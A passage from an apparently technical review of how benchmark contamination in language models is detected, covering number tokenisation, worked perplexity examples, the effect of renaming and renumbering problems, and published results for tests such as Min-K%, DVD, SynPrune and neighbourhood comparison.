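| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The counts for Mistral and Phi include a separate token for the space before the number. Changing 8 to 10 in the competition problem adds a token in all five families except Llama 3. Changing 16 to 25 doesn't change the token count in any of them.

According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split longer numbers into groups of three from the left, and *IGC* (2025) reports the same for Llama 3.1 8B. A tokeniser that groups digits this way turns 1234 into 123 and 4. Changing the last digit alters only the second token, but putting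 an extra 1 in front gives 112 and 34, which changes both tokens. With one token per digit, the extra 1 adds a token and leaves the others unchanged.

Differences in how models tokenise numbers affect the scores even when two models assign a number the same probability. Suppose that a three-digit number comes next and both models give every value from 100 to 999 the same probability. A model that encodes the number as a single token has a loss of ln 900, or 6.80 nats, on that token. A model that uses one token per digit has the same total loss, split into 2.20, 2.30 and 2.30, so its average loss per token is lower. The difference is greater for Min-K%, which uses only the least likely tokens. A token with a loss of 6.80 nats would probably be among them, and one with a loss of 2.30 might not.

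### A worked example

As an illustration, take a problem of 40 tokens in which one variable appears five times. A model that has never trained on the problem has an average loss of 2.0 nats per token, which gives a total loss of 80 nats and a perplexity of 7.39. A model that has memorised it has an average loss of 1.0, a total of 40 nats and a perplexity of 2.72. Training on the problem has therefore lowered the total loss by 40 nats.

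Suppose the variable's new name is also a single token. The loss on its first appearance is 6.0 nats, 4.5 more than the old name's 1.5. The loss on each of the four later appearances rises by 0.2 nats, because the model copies the unusual name slightly less reliably, and the total loss on the 35 unchanged tokens rises by 1.3 nats. The total increase is 6.6 nats.

| Version | Total cost (nats) | Average loss | Perplexity |
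|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, as published | 80.0 | 2.000 | 7.39 |
| Unseen, renamed | 86.6 | 2.165 | 8.71 |
| Memorised, as published | 40.0 | 1.000 | 2.72 |
| Memorised, renamed, with the whole saving intact | 46.6 | 1.165 | 3.21 |
| Memorised, renamed, with 15 nats of the saving lost | 61.6 | 1.540 | 4.66 |

In the fourth row, the renaming adds 6.6 nats, the same as for the unseen text. Both perplexities rise by 18%, but the increase is 1.32 points for the unseen text and 0.49 for the memorised text. Comparing points would make the unseen text look more sensitive to the edit, so the ratio of perplexities, or the difference in loss, is the better measure.

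The last row assumes that the renaming also breaks part of the memorised string. Perplexity then rises by 72% to 4.66, which is still well below the 7.39 of a model that has not seen the text. A threshold of 4 would flag the published text but miss its renamed copy, even though exposure still saves the model 25 of the original 40 nats.

The assumption that the new name is a single token affects the result. If the name takes three tokens, its five appearances add ten tokens to the text. Suppose the total cost still rises by only 6.6 nats, because the extra tokens are nearly certain once the first is in place. For the unseen model, the average is then 86.6/50 = 1.73 nats per token, and the perplexity falls from 7.39 to 5.65 even though the renamed text as a whole is less probable. Comparing total costs as well as averages would reveal the discrepancy.

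A new name can raise Min-K% more than it raises the plain average. With k set to 20%, Min-K% averages the losses of the eight least likely of the 40 tokens. Suppose that in the unseen text these eight have an average loss of 5.0 nats and the lowest loss among them is 4.0. The old name, with a loss of 1.5, is not one of the eight. The new name has a loss of 6.0, so it replaces the token with a loss of 4.0. Min-K% rises by (6.0 − 4.0)/8 = 0.25, from 5.00 to 5.25, while the full average rises by 4.5/40, or 0.11.

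The gap could be wider or disappear. If the old name had already been among the eight least likely tokens, Min-K% would have risen by 4.5/8, or 0.56. If all eight had losses above 6.0 nats, it would not have changed. A test that relies on a few unlikely tokens therefore responds erratically to renaming, because the result depends on whether the new name is one of them.

### Why names and numbers matter most

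A token's loss can't fall below zero, so training on a text can reduce it by at most what it would have been without that training. A closing bracket with a loss of 0.05 nats has almost no room to improve, while a given number with a loss of 4 nats has plenty. In the worked example, the eight least likely tokens make up a fifth of the text but account for 40 of the unseen text's 80 nats, and so for half the possible reduction. In a maths problem, many of the high-loss tokens will be the first appearances of names and numbers, since grammar and the logic of the problem constrain most of the rest. Renaming and number substitution replace these tokens.

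Number substitution can affect a model that has memorised a problem far more than one that has not seen it. Suppose that, after "a + b + c + d + e =", a model that has not seen the problem gives 8 a probability of 0.05 and 10 a probability of 0.06 (again, invented figures). Changing the 8 to a 10 lowers the loss on that token from 3.00 nats to 2.81. A model that has memorised the problem gives 8 a probability of 0.95. If the other numbers share the remaining 0.05 in their old proportions, 10 gets about 0.003, and the same edit raises the loss from 0.05 nats to 5.76, which is higher than the loss of the model that never saw the problem.

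*Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024) uses a similar distinction. It calls a token surprising if the model is confident about what should come next but gives the actual token a low probability. When the model is unsure what comes next, a low probability is weak evidence about whether it has seen the text. By this definition, an altered number is surprising in a memorised problem but not in an unfamiliar one.

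Changing the numbers in a question also changes every value computed from them in the solution. A model that can follow the algebra will predict most of these new values with little added loss, while a weaker model's loss will rise on each of them. If an evaluator changes the question but not the solution, the text contradicts itself and even a strong model's loss rises.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found that a 355-million-parameter model memorised the nouns, proper nouns and numerals in its training text noticeably faster than the verbs and adjectives. They suggest that these faster-learned words work like an identifier for a particular text. To test this, they put a unique number in front of every training example for a 125-million-parameter model, and memorisation sped up. Part of the gain came from enlarging the model's vocabulary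 to hold the new identifiers, but using the identifiers added more. The study counted a token as memorised whenever it was the model's top prediction, so the counts include tokens that were easy to guess anyway.

For code, the most direct test is SynPrune, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*. It builds on the idea that some tokens reveal nothing about a particular author. In Python, for example, an opening bracket requires a closing one, and a "for" requires an "in". The team drew up 47 such rules from the Python documentation, removed the tokens that the rules determine, and averaged the negative log-probabilities of the remaining tokens, which included variable names and choices of logic. The rules covered 38.4% of the tokens in their benchmark.

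On four models trained on the Pile, with equal numbers of members and non-members, SynPrune's AUC was between 0.597 and 0.613, while the plain loss test's was between 0.333 and 0.437. At first sight, this strongly supports the view that names and similar tokens carry the signal and grammar obscures it.

An AUC well below 0.5 means the models predicted the members worse than the non-members, so something other than membership separated the two groups. The members were functions from the Pile and averaged 14 lines, while the non-members came from software projects created in 2024 or later and averaged 25 lines. In a shorter function, the model has less earlier text to copy from, so the first appearances of names weigh more in the average over its tokens.

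The direction of the test also matters. The scoring rule that Li, Chen and colleagues print for SynPrune labels a function a member if the average loss of the tokens left after pruning is above a threshold, which is the reverse of the usual rule. Reversing the plain loss test the same way gives AUCs of 0.616, 0.563, 0.667 and 0.567, which average 0.603, compared with 0.605 for SynPrune. The team may not have run the printed formula, because the best thresholds, between about 0.004 and 0.025, are implausibly small for an average token loss. Still, the benchmark gives no clear evidence that removing grammatical tokens helped. The argument about how far a token's loss can fall when it is already low still holds, since it is only arithmetic.

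Studies of fine-tuned models give a more qualified picture:

- *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model, but only on the tokens that the fine-tuned model finds difficult. This beat seven earlier tests on three of four datasets.
- *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tokens whose loss fell most in fine-tuning were poor evidence of membership. Many were common to the whole subject area, so their loss also fell in texts that the model had not trained on. The average fall was 0.393 nats per token for members and 0.331 for non-members.
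- *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) found that some tokens contribute more than others, but that the signal for a whole text builds up over many of them.

These results suggest that a token is useful evidence of memorisation if it is hard to guess and specific to one text. The letter x is neither, since thousands of maths problems use it. The pair of conditions with 8 and 16 on the right-hand side is much more specific. So changing the numbers in a typical competition problem should remove more of the signal than swapping one set of ordinary letters for another. In a program with distinctive names, renaming might matter more.

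The evidence about rare words conflicts. *How much do language models memorize?* found that, among the documents a model had memorised to some degree, those with more rare words were memorised more. The document that ranked highest for rare words was a sequence of Japanese words in a training set of 260,000 mostly English samples. The model could reproduce all of it from a single token. But Prashanth and colleagues found that rare tokens made sequences less likely to be memorised when the sequences occurred only a few times in training and did not follow a simple pattern.

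Different definitions of memorisation may explain part of the disagreement. Prashanth and colleagues count a text as memorised only if the model reproduces it exactly. A rare word whose loss falls from 10 nats to 4 contributes heavily to a lower perplexity. But its probability is still only about 0.02, so it is unlikely to be the model's first choice, and one wrong word is enough to fail the exact-match test. Rare names could therefore lower a text's perplexity more than common ones while making it harder to reproduce word for word.

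### Broken memory and unusual wording

When perplexity rises after an edit, there are two possible causes. The edit may have broken a string that the model had memorised, or it may have replaced conventional wording with something less natural. To separate them, let B(x) be the cost of the text to an otherwise identical model that never trained on it, and let A(x) = B(x) − C(x) be the saving due to exposure. Then for an edited copy x′:

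C(x′) − C(x) = [B(x′) − B(x)] + [A(x) − A(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the wording and the second is the loss of memory. In the worked example they were 6.6 and 15 nats, for a total of 21.6. An evaluator who measures only the target model sees only the total, and a clumsy renaming of a text the model had never seen could produce the same figure. Estimating the two parts separately requires some information about B, for example from another model.

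For ordinary text, the wording effect alone can be large. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used the published training data of the OLMo 2 models to count exactly how often sentences from six classic novels appeared in it. Nik Khah then took 92 of these sentences, each 10 to 16 words long, replaced one word in each with a near-synonym of the same style, and checked that the new version did not occur in the data. The original had a lower loss in 92% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model, with a typical gap of about 0.4 nats per token. This adds up to at least 4 to 6.4 nats per sentence for one changed word, about the size of the renaming effect assumed above.

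If memory had caused the gap, the gap should have grown with the number of copies. In models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, it was about the same whether the original appeared once or several hundred times. At 13 billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 for sentences with fewer than ten copies to 0.57 for those with a hundred or more, but the margins of error overlapped. Nik Khah concludes that in this range the gap reflects the novelist's better choice of word.

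The pattern changed for twelve famous lines, such as the openings of well-known books, whose median count was 1,192 copies. For these lines the gap grew with model size, from 0.55 to 0.79 to 0.93 nats per token, which fits memorisation better than an effect of wording. The sample is only twelve sentences, and nobody has repeated the measurement on mathematics. A published problem copied across hundreds of websites could show either pattern.

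The wording effect is well known in code. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) replaced variable names with dummy ones to limit the influence of memorised code, and notes that such changes also raise a text's loss by making the code less natural to the model. The loss would rise even for a program that had never been online, because placeholders such as "VAR_0" are rare in code that people write.

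The wording effect can also be negative. In up to 8% of Nik Khah's pairs, the edited sentence's perplexity was no higher than the original's. Renaming variables can easily lower perplexity. Suppose a cylinder problem was first published with the odd variable names that Hao and colleagues chose, and an evaluator changes them to r and h. The formula is now in its standard form, so perplexity falls even for a model that was not trained on the problem.

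In an illustrative case, a passage has 40 tokens both before and after renaming. A model that has not seen the passage has a total loss of 92 nats on the oddly named version (perplexity 9.97) and 80 nats on the conventional one (perplexity 7.39). A model that has memorised the odd version has a loss 40 nats lower on it, or 52 nats (perplexity 3.67). If the renaming removes 15 nats of that reduction, the model's loss on the conventional version is 80 − 25 = 55 nats, and its perplexity rises only to 3.96. The conventional names offset most of the lost reduction, so the evaluator sees a rise of 8%, less than half of the 18% that the earlier renaming caused in a text the model had never seen.

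## When the model saw an altered copy

Most of the examples so far assume that the model trained on the published text. Under variant contamination, it trained on an edited copy instead. An evaluator who finds an ordinary perplexity for the published text may then wrongly conclude that the problem did not leak, which is a missed detection.

Missed detections matter because training on a variant can raise a model's score a lot. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the test questions of several benchmarks and then trained other models on the reworded versions. After training on reworded GSM8K questions, Llama 2 13B raised its accuracy on the originals from 28.7% to 95.3%, compared with 100% after training on the test set itself. The reworded example they print keeps every number,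 so the answer stays the same and a model can memorise it. On HumanEval, the gain was smaller when the copies were less similar to the original. CodeLlama 13B went from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on rewritten Python solutions, but only to 48.2% after training on translations into C. In their checks, a search for shared ten-word sequences, a common way to clean training data, found none of the reworded items.

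Yang, Chiang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found that MathInstruct, a collection of problems for fine-tuning, contains reworded versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. They left open whether a copy with new numbers should count. In a GSM8K test question, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In another GSM8K question, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both questions ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages, and the same steps give 50 for the first and 47 for the second. Yang, Chiang and colleagues suspect that training on such pairs teaches a model the pattern of the solution and little else, but they did not test this.

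### What a near-copy is worth

How well a perplexity test detects that a model trained on an altered copy depends on how much that training lowers the model's perplexity on the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured this in *Mosaic Memory* with artificial passages of 100 tokens. They inserted ten copies of each passage into a collection of books, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books once, and compared its loss on the passages with that of a reference model. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy. The AUC was 0.78 when each near-copy had 16 tokens replaced, and 0.68 when each had 32 replaced.

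*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, a later and larger version of the work, reports results of this kind as the share of an exact copy's effect that a near-copy retains. If nine near-copies raise the AUC as much as six more exact copies would, each near-copy counts as 6/9, or about 0.67, of an exact copy. The figures below come from that paper and apply to GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model.

| How the near-copies differ from the 100-token passage | Worth, in exact copies |
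|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Memorisation depended more on shared wording than on shared meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept more of the original tokens than Llama's and led to more memorisation of the original, but no more than copies with 20 random replacements, which badly damage the meaning. Training on a variant that preserves the mathematics but not the wording may therefore have little effect on the original's perplexity.

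These values don't transfer directly to variant contamination, where the training data contains no exact copy of the passage. Every set of near-copies in the experiment included the original once, so the experiment measured what near-copies add to an exact copy. The models were also small, and larger ones might retain more of the meaning.

In the published text of the competition problem, the five letters appear 16 times, while the 8 and the 16 appear once each. Renaming the variables changes far more tokens than changing the numbers, so by token count, training on a renamed copy should lower the loss on the original less than training on a renumbered copy. But the numbers are more specific to this problem than the letters, as the previous section explained, and a model trained on a renumbered copy would not learn them. Training on that copy could therefore lower the loss on most of the problem,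 but not on the tokens that give the strongest evidence of exposure.

### Rewritten maths and science problems

Liang and colleagues built the most direct test of missed detection for mathematics. They had GPT-4o rewrite olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and graduate-level questions from many fields in SuperGPQA. It could change names and objects, the scenario, the numbers, and the order and style of the narrative. GPT-4o then checked the variants, which was meant to remove any that had errors or did not match the original. The team fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one Llama 3.1 model on the variants, then ran the memorisation tests on the originals.

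The table gives the range of AUCs over the four Qwen models. Full fine-tuning used one pass through the data and LoRA used ten. DVD is Liang and colleagues' own test.

| Test | Omni-MATH, full | Omni-MATH, LoRA | SuperGPQA, full | SuperGPQA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.544–0.557 | 0.543–0.572 | 0.513–0.520 | 0.370–0.495 |
| Loss | 0.626–0.650 | 0.556–0.572 | 0.404–0.409 | 0.333–0.379 |
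| Min-K% | 0.538–0.578 | 0.505–0.549 | 0.492–0.539 | 0.341–0.519 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.680–0.694 | 0.608–0.648 | 0.422–0.463 | 0.364–0.456 |
| DVD | 0.667–0.747 | 0.715–0.771 | 0.708–0.770 | 0.674–0.751 |

On Omni-MATH, perplexity did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55. If the scores of exposed and clean items followed normal curves of equal width, perplexity would catch about 7% of the exposed items at a false positive rate of 5%. Min-K%++, with an AUC of 0.68, would catch about 16%.

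Liang and colleagues' tables do not include a model trained on exact copies of the same problems, so the result does not show that rewriting caused the misses. Perplexity might have done almost as badly on exact copies. Sela's experiments make this plausible, since perplexity barely detected exact copies of MATH problems after fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 8, the setting that Liang and colleagues also used.

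On SuperGPQA, several tests had AUCs well below 0.5. As with the SynPrune benchmark, this suggests that something other than exposure separated the two groups. The loss test's AUC stayed between 0.404 and 0.409 across models that differ twentyfold in size, although larger models usually memorise more. A fixed difference between the two sets of texts, such as the length or difficulty of their answers, would produce this pattern. Running the tests on the models before fine-tuning would show whether such a difference exists, but the tables do not include that comparison either.

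Reversing the loss test would raise its AUC on SuperGPQA from 0.333 to 0.667, but it would make the already weak test on Omni-MATH worse. The reversal would not help an evaluator, who has no way to know in advance which direction applies to a given benchmark.

It is also unclear how deeply the rewriting changed the problems. In one printed case, "16 students took part in a competition" becomes "A group of sixteen participants joined a contest". The table marks the numbers as rewritten, but they are only spelled out, so the answer doesn't change. In the variant of the five-variable problem, the 8 and 16 do change, but the table marks the numbers as untouched. None of the likelihood tests flagged either problem. Liang and colleagues' explanation for the second miss is that the model had seen the version with a to e and 8 but not the one with x to v and 10. That is the reverse of their experiment,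 although the same reasoning would apply in either direction.

The tests scored the reference answer given the question, so the wording of the question affected the result only as context. The result depends most on how much of the original solution the variant's solution keeps. A copy with the same numbers can share whole lines of algebra with the original, while a copy with new numbers shares the steps but few of the intermediate values.

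### A test based on variation between answers

DVD (Detection via Variance of generation Distribution) does not score the published answer at all. The evaluator has the model answer the question 50 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. For each answer, the test adds up the log-probabilities of the k least likely tokens and divides by the answer's length T:

D = (1/T) × Σ ln p(t), summed over the k least likely tokens

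The score is the variance of D over the 50 answers, and a high variance suggests exposure. Liang and colleagues argue that a model trained on a variant follows the memorised solution in some answers, where even the least likely tokens have fairly high probabilities, and drifts away from it and improvises in others. A model that has not trained on a variant only improvises, so its lowest token probabilities vary less between answers.

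If the model follows the memorised solution in a share π of its answers, the variance is

Var(D) = π σ_M² + (1 − π) σ_U² + π(1 − π)(μ_M − μ_U)²

where μ_M and σ_M² are the mean and variance of D for memorised answers, and μ_U and σ_U² are those for improvised ones. As an invented example, let D average −0.1 for memorised answers and −0.3 for improvised ones, with a variance of 0.0025 in each mode. If the model follows the memorised solution half the time, the last term adds 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The total is 0.0125, five times the variance for an item the model never trained on.

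If the model follows the memorised solution every time, π is 1, the last term of the formula vanishes and the variance returns to 0.0025, so a thoroughly memorised problem could look clean. Answer length also affects D because k is fixed. For example, 20 tokens whose log-probabilities sum to −60 give D = −0.30 in a 200-token answer but −0.15 in a 400-token one. A question that invites both short and long answers can therefore have a high variance without any exposure. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on length and answer format, and recommend calibrating it separately for each kind of task.

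The evidence for the two modes comes from 100 randomly chosen items, where the summed log-probabilities of the least likely tokens formed two peaks for exposed items and a single smooth peak for clean ones. DVD also had the highest AUC in most settings and was the only test to stay above 0.66 on both benchmarks. However, its results also lack a comparison with the models before fine-tuning, which matters because some questions may produce more varied answers from any model.

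DVD did not score highest in every test, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent. After full fine-tuning on Omni-MATH, it scored 0.667 on the 32-billion-parameter model, against 0.681 for Min-K%++. Liang and colleagues report a similar spread between repeated runs on another model, so this result is better treated as a tie. The choice of k matters more. On the 3-billion-parameter model, DVD's AUC peaked at 0.751 with k = 22 and fell to about 0.58 at the ends of the tested range, roughly 5 to 35. Min-K%++ scored 0.693 on that model. The team's setting of 20 is close to the best value on data they used for evaluation, but an evaluator working with an unfamiliar model would not know the best value.

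### Twenty-three changes to Java code

Edits to code had a much smaller effect on likelihood tests. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, fine-tuned eight code models on about 13,000 Java files. For each model, they trained one version on the original files and others on files altered by one of 23 rules, such as renaming variables, changing the type of loop or reversing conditions. The rules are meant to preserve each program's behaviour, which was unchanged in 97.4% of the 1,150 altered samples checked manually. The researchers then ran the loss test, Min-K% and the zlib ratio on the original files.

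Unlike the Omni-MATH experiment, this design includes a control model trained on the exact files, which shows how well each test works without editing. Renaming lowered the AUC more than any other single rule on most of the models. The table shows the results for the loss test.

| Model | Passes through the data | AUC, trained on originals | AUC, trained on renamed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 5 | 0.969 | 0.889 |
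| CodeGen 350M | 2 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 3 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Stable Code 3B | 3 | 0.989 | 0.966 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 3 | 0.985 | 0.937 |
| Mellum 4B | 3 | 0.985 | 0.936 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 2 | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2 | 0.915 | 0.906 |

The largest fall in AUC, from 0.954 to 0.852, leaves the test with more than three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The loss is greater at a strict threshold. Under the same assumption of normal curves, at a false positive rate of 5%, the test would catch about 77% of the exposed files when the model trained on the originals and about 43% when it trained on renamed copies. On the two 7-billion-parameter models, renaming lowered AUC by only about one point.

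Yang, Velasco and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the edits, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of training length. Their two 7-billion-parameter models trained for two passes through the data, while most of the smaller models trained for three. CodeGen, the only small model with two passes, also lost less than three points. StarCoder2 7B had an AUC of just 0.759 on exact copies, so it had memorised less to begin with.

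Some of the smaller differences may be noise. One rule, which replaces a constant with an expression of the same value, left most of each file unchanged. Yet it lowered the loss test's AUC from 0.909 to 0.836 on DeepSeek-Coder and raised it from 0.814 to 0.857 on CodeGen. Applying all 23 rules together, including renaming, lowered the AUC on DeepSeek-Coder only from 0.954 to 0.926, a smaller drop than renaming alone caused. Both results are hard to explain by the amount of altered text. The AUCs are averages over 1,000 resamplings of the test files, which accounts for variation in the choice of files but not between training runs. With one trained model per condition, a shift of a few points could come from training alone.

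Unnatural code did not reliably lower the AUC. Four programmers rated how much each rule for altering the code damaged readability and broke coding conventions, on a scale from 1 to 4. Renaming, which used random strings, scored highest at 3.52. Two rules that scored above 2.9 did not lower the tests' AUC, but the rule for constants, which scored 2.88, lowered it on several models.

### Why the two experiments disagree

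After training on variants, the loss test had an AUC between 0.33 and 0.65 in Liang and colleagues' experiments and between 0.75 and 0.97 in the renaming experiment on code. One reason is probably that renaming leaves more of the text intact. It changes the names in a Java file but keeps the keywords, punctuation, structure and calls to outside libraries. The testers also scored only the first 200 words of each file, and Java files usually open with package names and import statements, which contain no variables. By contrast, GPT-4o could change the names, setting, numbers and style of a maths problem at once. If a near-copy contributes to memorisation roughly in line with the tokens it shares with the original, a renamed Java file should leave a much stronger trace than a fully rewritten solution.

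Depth of editing can't be the whole explanation, because light edits also cause perplexity tests to miss memorised problems in some settings. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, where the evaluator edits a problem that the model has apparently memorised. They collected problems from past AIME contests and MATH-500 that a model could complete word for word, and had a language model produce altered copies. On Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity flagged 87.6% of the originals, 29.2% of the rephrased copies and 19.0% of the copies with light surface edits. Part of the reason is that the threshold suited the published texts but was too strict for edited ones, as the share of clean problems flagged also fell, from 1.1% to 0.4% or less.

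The 87.6% figure for originals also doesn't fairly reflect perplexity's power. He and colleagues labelled a problem as contaminated if the model recited it, and recited text must have low perplexity, so the test started with the easiest cases. The clean problems came from newer sources, so the two groups may also differ in style. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity flagged 70.0% of the contaminated originals but also 39.7% of the clean ones.

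The kind of text also matters. Maths solutions contain long stretches of standard phrasing and algebra that a capable model already predicts well, and the Qwen models had been trained to follow instructions and solve problems, so training on a variant can lower the loss only slightly. Olympiad problems are also public, so some of the "clean" Omni-MATH problems may have been in Qwen's pretraining data, which would narrow the gap between the groups before any fine-tuning. The loss had more room to fall on the Java files, because a model cannot guess one project's class names and library calls as easily, and a renamed copy still contains many of them.

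Model size explains little of the disagreement. The AUCs of the likelihood tests on Omni-MATH hardly changed between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and in the code experiment size was confounded with the number of training passes. The amount of training is a more likely explanation. Most of the code models were trained for three or more passes over the files, and their AUCs on exact copies were far higher than those of any likelihood test in Liang and colleagues' tables. Ten passes with LoRA on Omni-MATH did not produce AUCs that high, perhaps because a rank-8 LoRA trains so few parameters.

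### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Both experiments planted the variants by fine-tuning. This models one real risk reasonably well, since developers fine-tune on large sets of generated problems, and the MathInstruct example shows that such sets can contain reworded test items. It is a poorer model of a variant in a pretraining corpus, where one problem is a tiny share of the text. Even in the experiments with artificial passages, which made a single pass over mostly ordinary books, the planted copies made up about 100,000 of 8.8 million tokens, or 1.1%.

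For mathematics, the best comparison is *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025), which uses natural exposure. Its dataset has 100 problems with solutions, half from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages on which the tested models had trained, and half from offline documents and 2025 competitions. Min-K%, n-gram accuracy and a test based on sampled answers all failed to separate the two halves reliably, and combining them did not help much. Mathis attributes this to exposure being subtler in pretraining than in fine-tuning. With only 100 problems, the experiment could have missed a weak signal. But the OpenWebMath problems were exact copies of training text, and tests that struggle with exact copies have little chance of detecting exposure to a single variant.

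Detectors may also respond differently to fine-tuned and natural exposure. LogitTrace is a classifier that uses how a model's preference for particular digits develops across its layers. He and colleagues trained it on the problems that models could already reproduce, then fine-tuned a model on other problems for 32 passes and applied the same classifier. At the highest LoRA rank, the model completed 78.5% of these problems word for word, but the classifier flagged only 45.1% as contaminated. The classifier may have learned features of natural memorisation that fine-tuning does not reproduce, or features of the older contest problems that are unrelated to memorisation.

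A rough calculation suggests that a single variant would leave only a faint trace after pretraining. In the OLMo experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one exact copy raised the log-probability of a document by 0.0221 nats per token. If a variant has 0.6 of the effect of an exact copy, and the effect scales in proportion, it would save about 0.013 nats per token and lower perplexity by 1.3%. Changing one word in Nik Khah's sentences had about thirty times that effect on the loss. Ten variants of the same problem would have about the effect of six exact copies. Banaei and colleagues could identify most research papers after about that many exposures, but they had a near-perfect reference model, and a competition problem gives a test far less text to work with.

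## Comparing a problem with its own variants

Outside evaluators have no reference model as close to the target as the one Banaei and colleagues used. A contrast test instead compares the published text with edited copies. The evaluator changes a word, a name or a number, scores the original and every copy with the target model, and checks whether the original's loss is unusually low. If the copies were not in the training data and read as naturally as the original, their loss is a fair estimate of what the original's loss would have been if it had not been in the training data either.

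The naturalness condition causes most of the difficulty, because the whole change in loss in a contrast test is counted as memorisation, including any part caused by the wording.

### Neighbourhood comparison

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, introduced a version of this test with four steps:

1. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, suggests replacements for the words of the text. The team blurs the original word instead of hiding it, because BERT might otherwise complete "The movie was" with "bad" when the original word was "great".
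2. Each replacement gets a suitability score, which is BERT's probability for it divided by one minus BERT's probability for the original word. If BERT gives the original word 0.6 and an alternative 0.3, the alternative scores 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.
3. The 100 most suitable replacements produce 100 copies, called neighbours, each with one word changed.
4. The target model scores the text and its neighbours. The test predicts "member" if the score below is under a threshold γ.

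score(x) = L(x) − (1/n) × Σ L(x̃ᵢ)

The team fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia excerpts. The neighbourhood test had AUCs of 0.79 on news, 0.77 on tweets and 0.62 on Wikipedia, against 0.64, 0.60 and 0.52 for the plain loss test. An ideal reference model, trained on different texts from the same source, did better, with 0.94, 0.89 and 0.90. At a false positive rate of 1%, the neighbourhood test identified 8.3% of the news summaries in the training set, the loss test 3.5% and the ideal reference model 18.9%.

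The test detected more members when it used more neighbours. With only five, it detected 3.0% of the news members at the same false positive rate. Replacing two words per neighbour instead of one cut the detection rate from 8.3% to 4.1%, probably because each extra replacement adds a wording effect that varies between texts.

Mattern and colleagues argue that neighbours with the same meaning and grammar should be interchangeable with the original, and so have very similar likelihoods under any model of text. Nik Khah's results on sentences from novels contradict this, since swapping in a single near-synonym raised the loss by about 0.4 nats per token whether the original had appeared once or hundreds of times. The neighbourhood test can still work if this gap is roughly constant, because the threshold can be set to allow for it. In the earlier 40-token example, with the renamed copy as the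 only neighbour, the score is −0.165 for the unseen problem and −0.540 for the memorised one that lost part of its saving. Any threshold between these scores classifies both problems correctly, but an evaluator needs known members and non-members to find one.

Single-word replacement also doesn't suit mathematics or code. Changing the 8 in the competition problem alters the answer, and changing only one of the three appearances of *a* creates a sixth unknown, so a variable has to change everywhere at once.

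### Ranking a program against its renamed copies

*SrDetection* makes consistent changes of this kind to programs and needs no threshold. It prompts a language model to write ten versions of a program with new names for its functions, parameters and variables, but the same logic, formatting and line breaks. It uses another prompt to replace the sample test cases in the problem statement. The test flags the program as leaked if the original has lower perplexity than all ten variants.

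The rule flags the ship-loading program described earlier because its perplexity of 1.71 was below those of its variants, which ranged from 2.03 to 2.76. The gap is 0.17 to 0.48 nats per token, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the result. In the 40-token example, the original has a lower loss than its renamed copy in both the memorised and unseen cases, so the rule would flag both cases if the other nine copies behaved the same way.

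The team evaluated the test on APPS, a large set of programming problems. They further trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on half of a selected set of problems, mixed with five parts general web text, and held out the other half. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for members (problems used in the further training) and non-members. For members, F1 combines precision, the share of flagged problems that are members, with recall, the share of members flagged.

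| Variants per program | Qwen2.5-7B, 1 epoch | Qwen2.5-7B, 5 epochs | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 epoch | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 83.1 | 67.2 | 77.1 |
| 10 | 74.8 | 90.5 | 70.0 | 84.1 |

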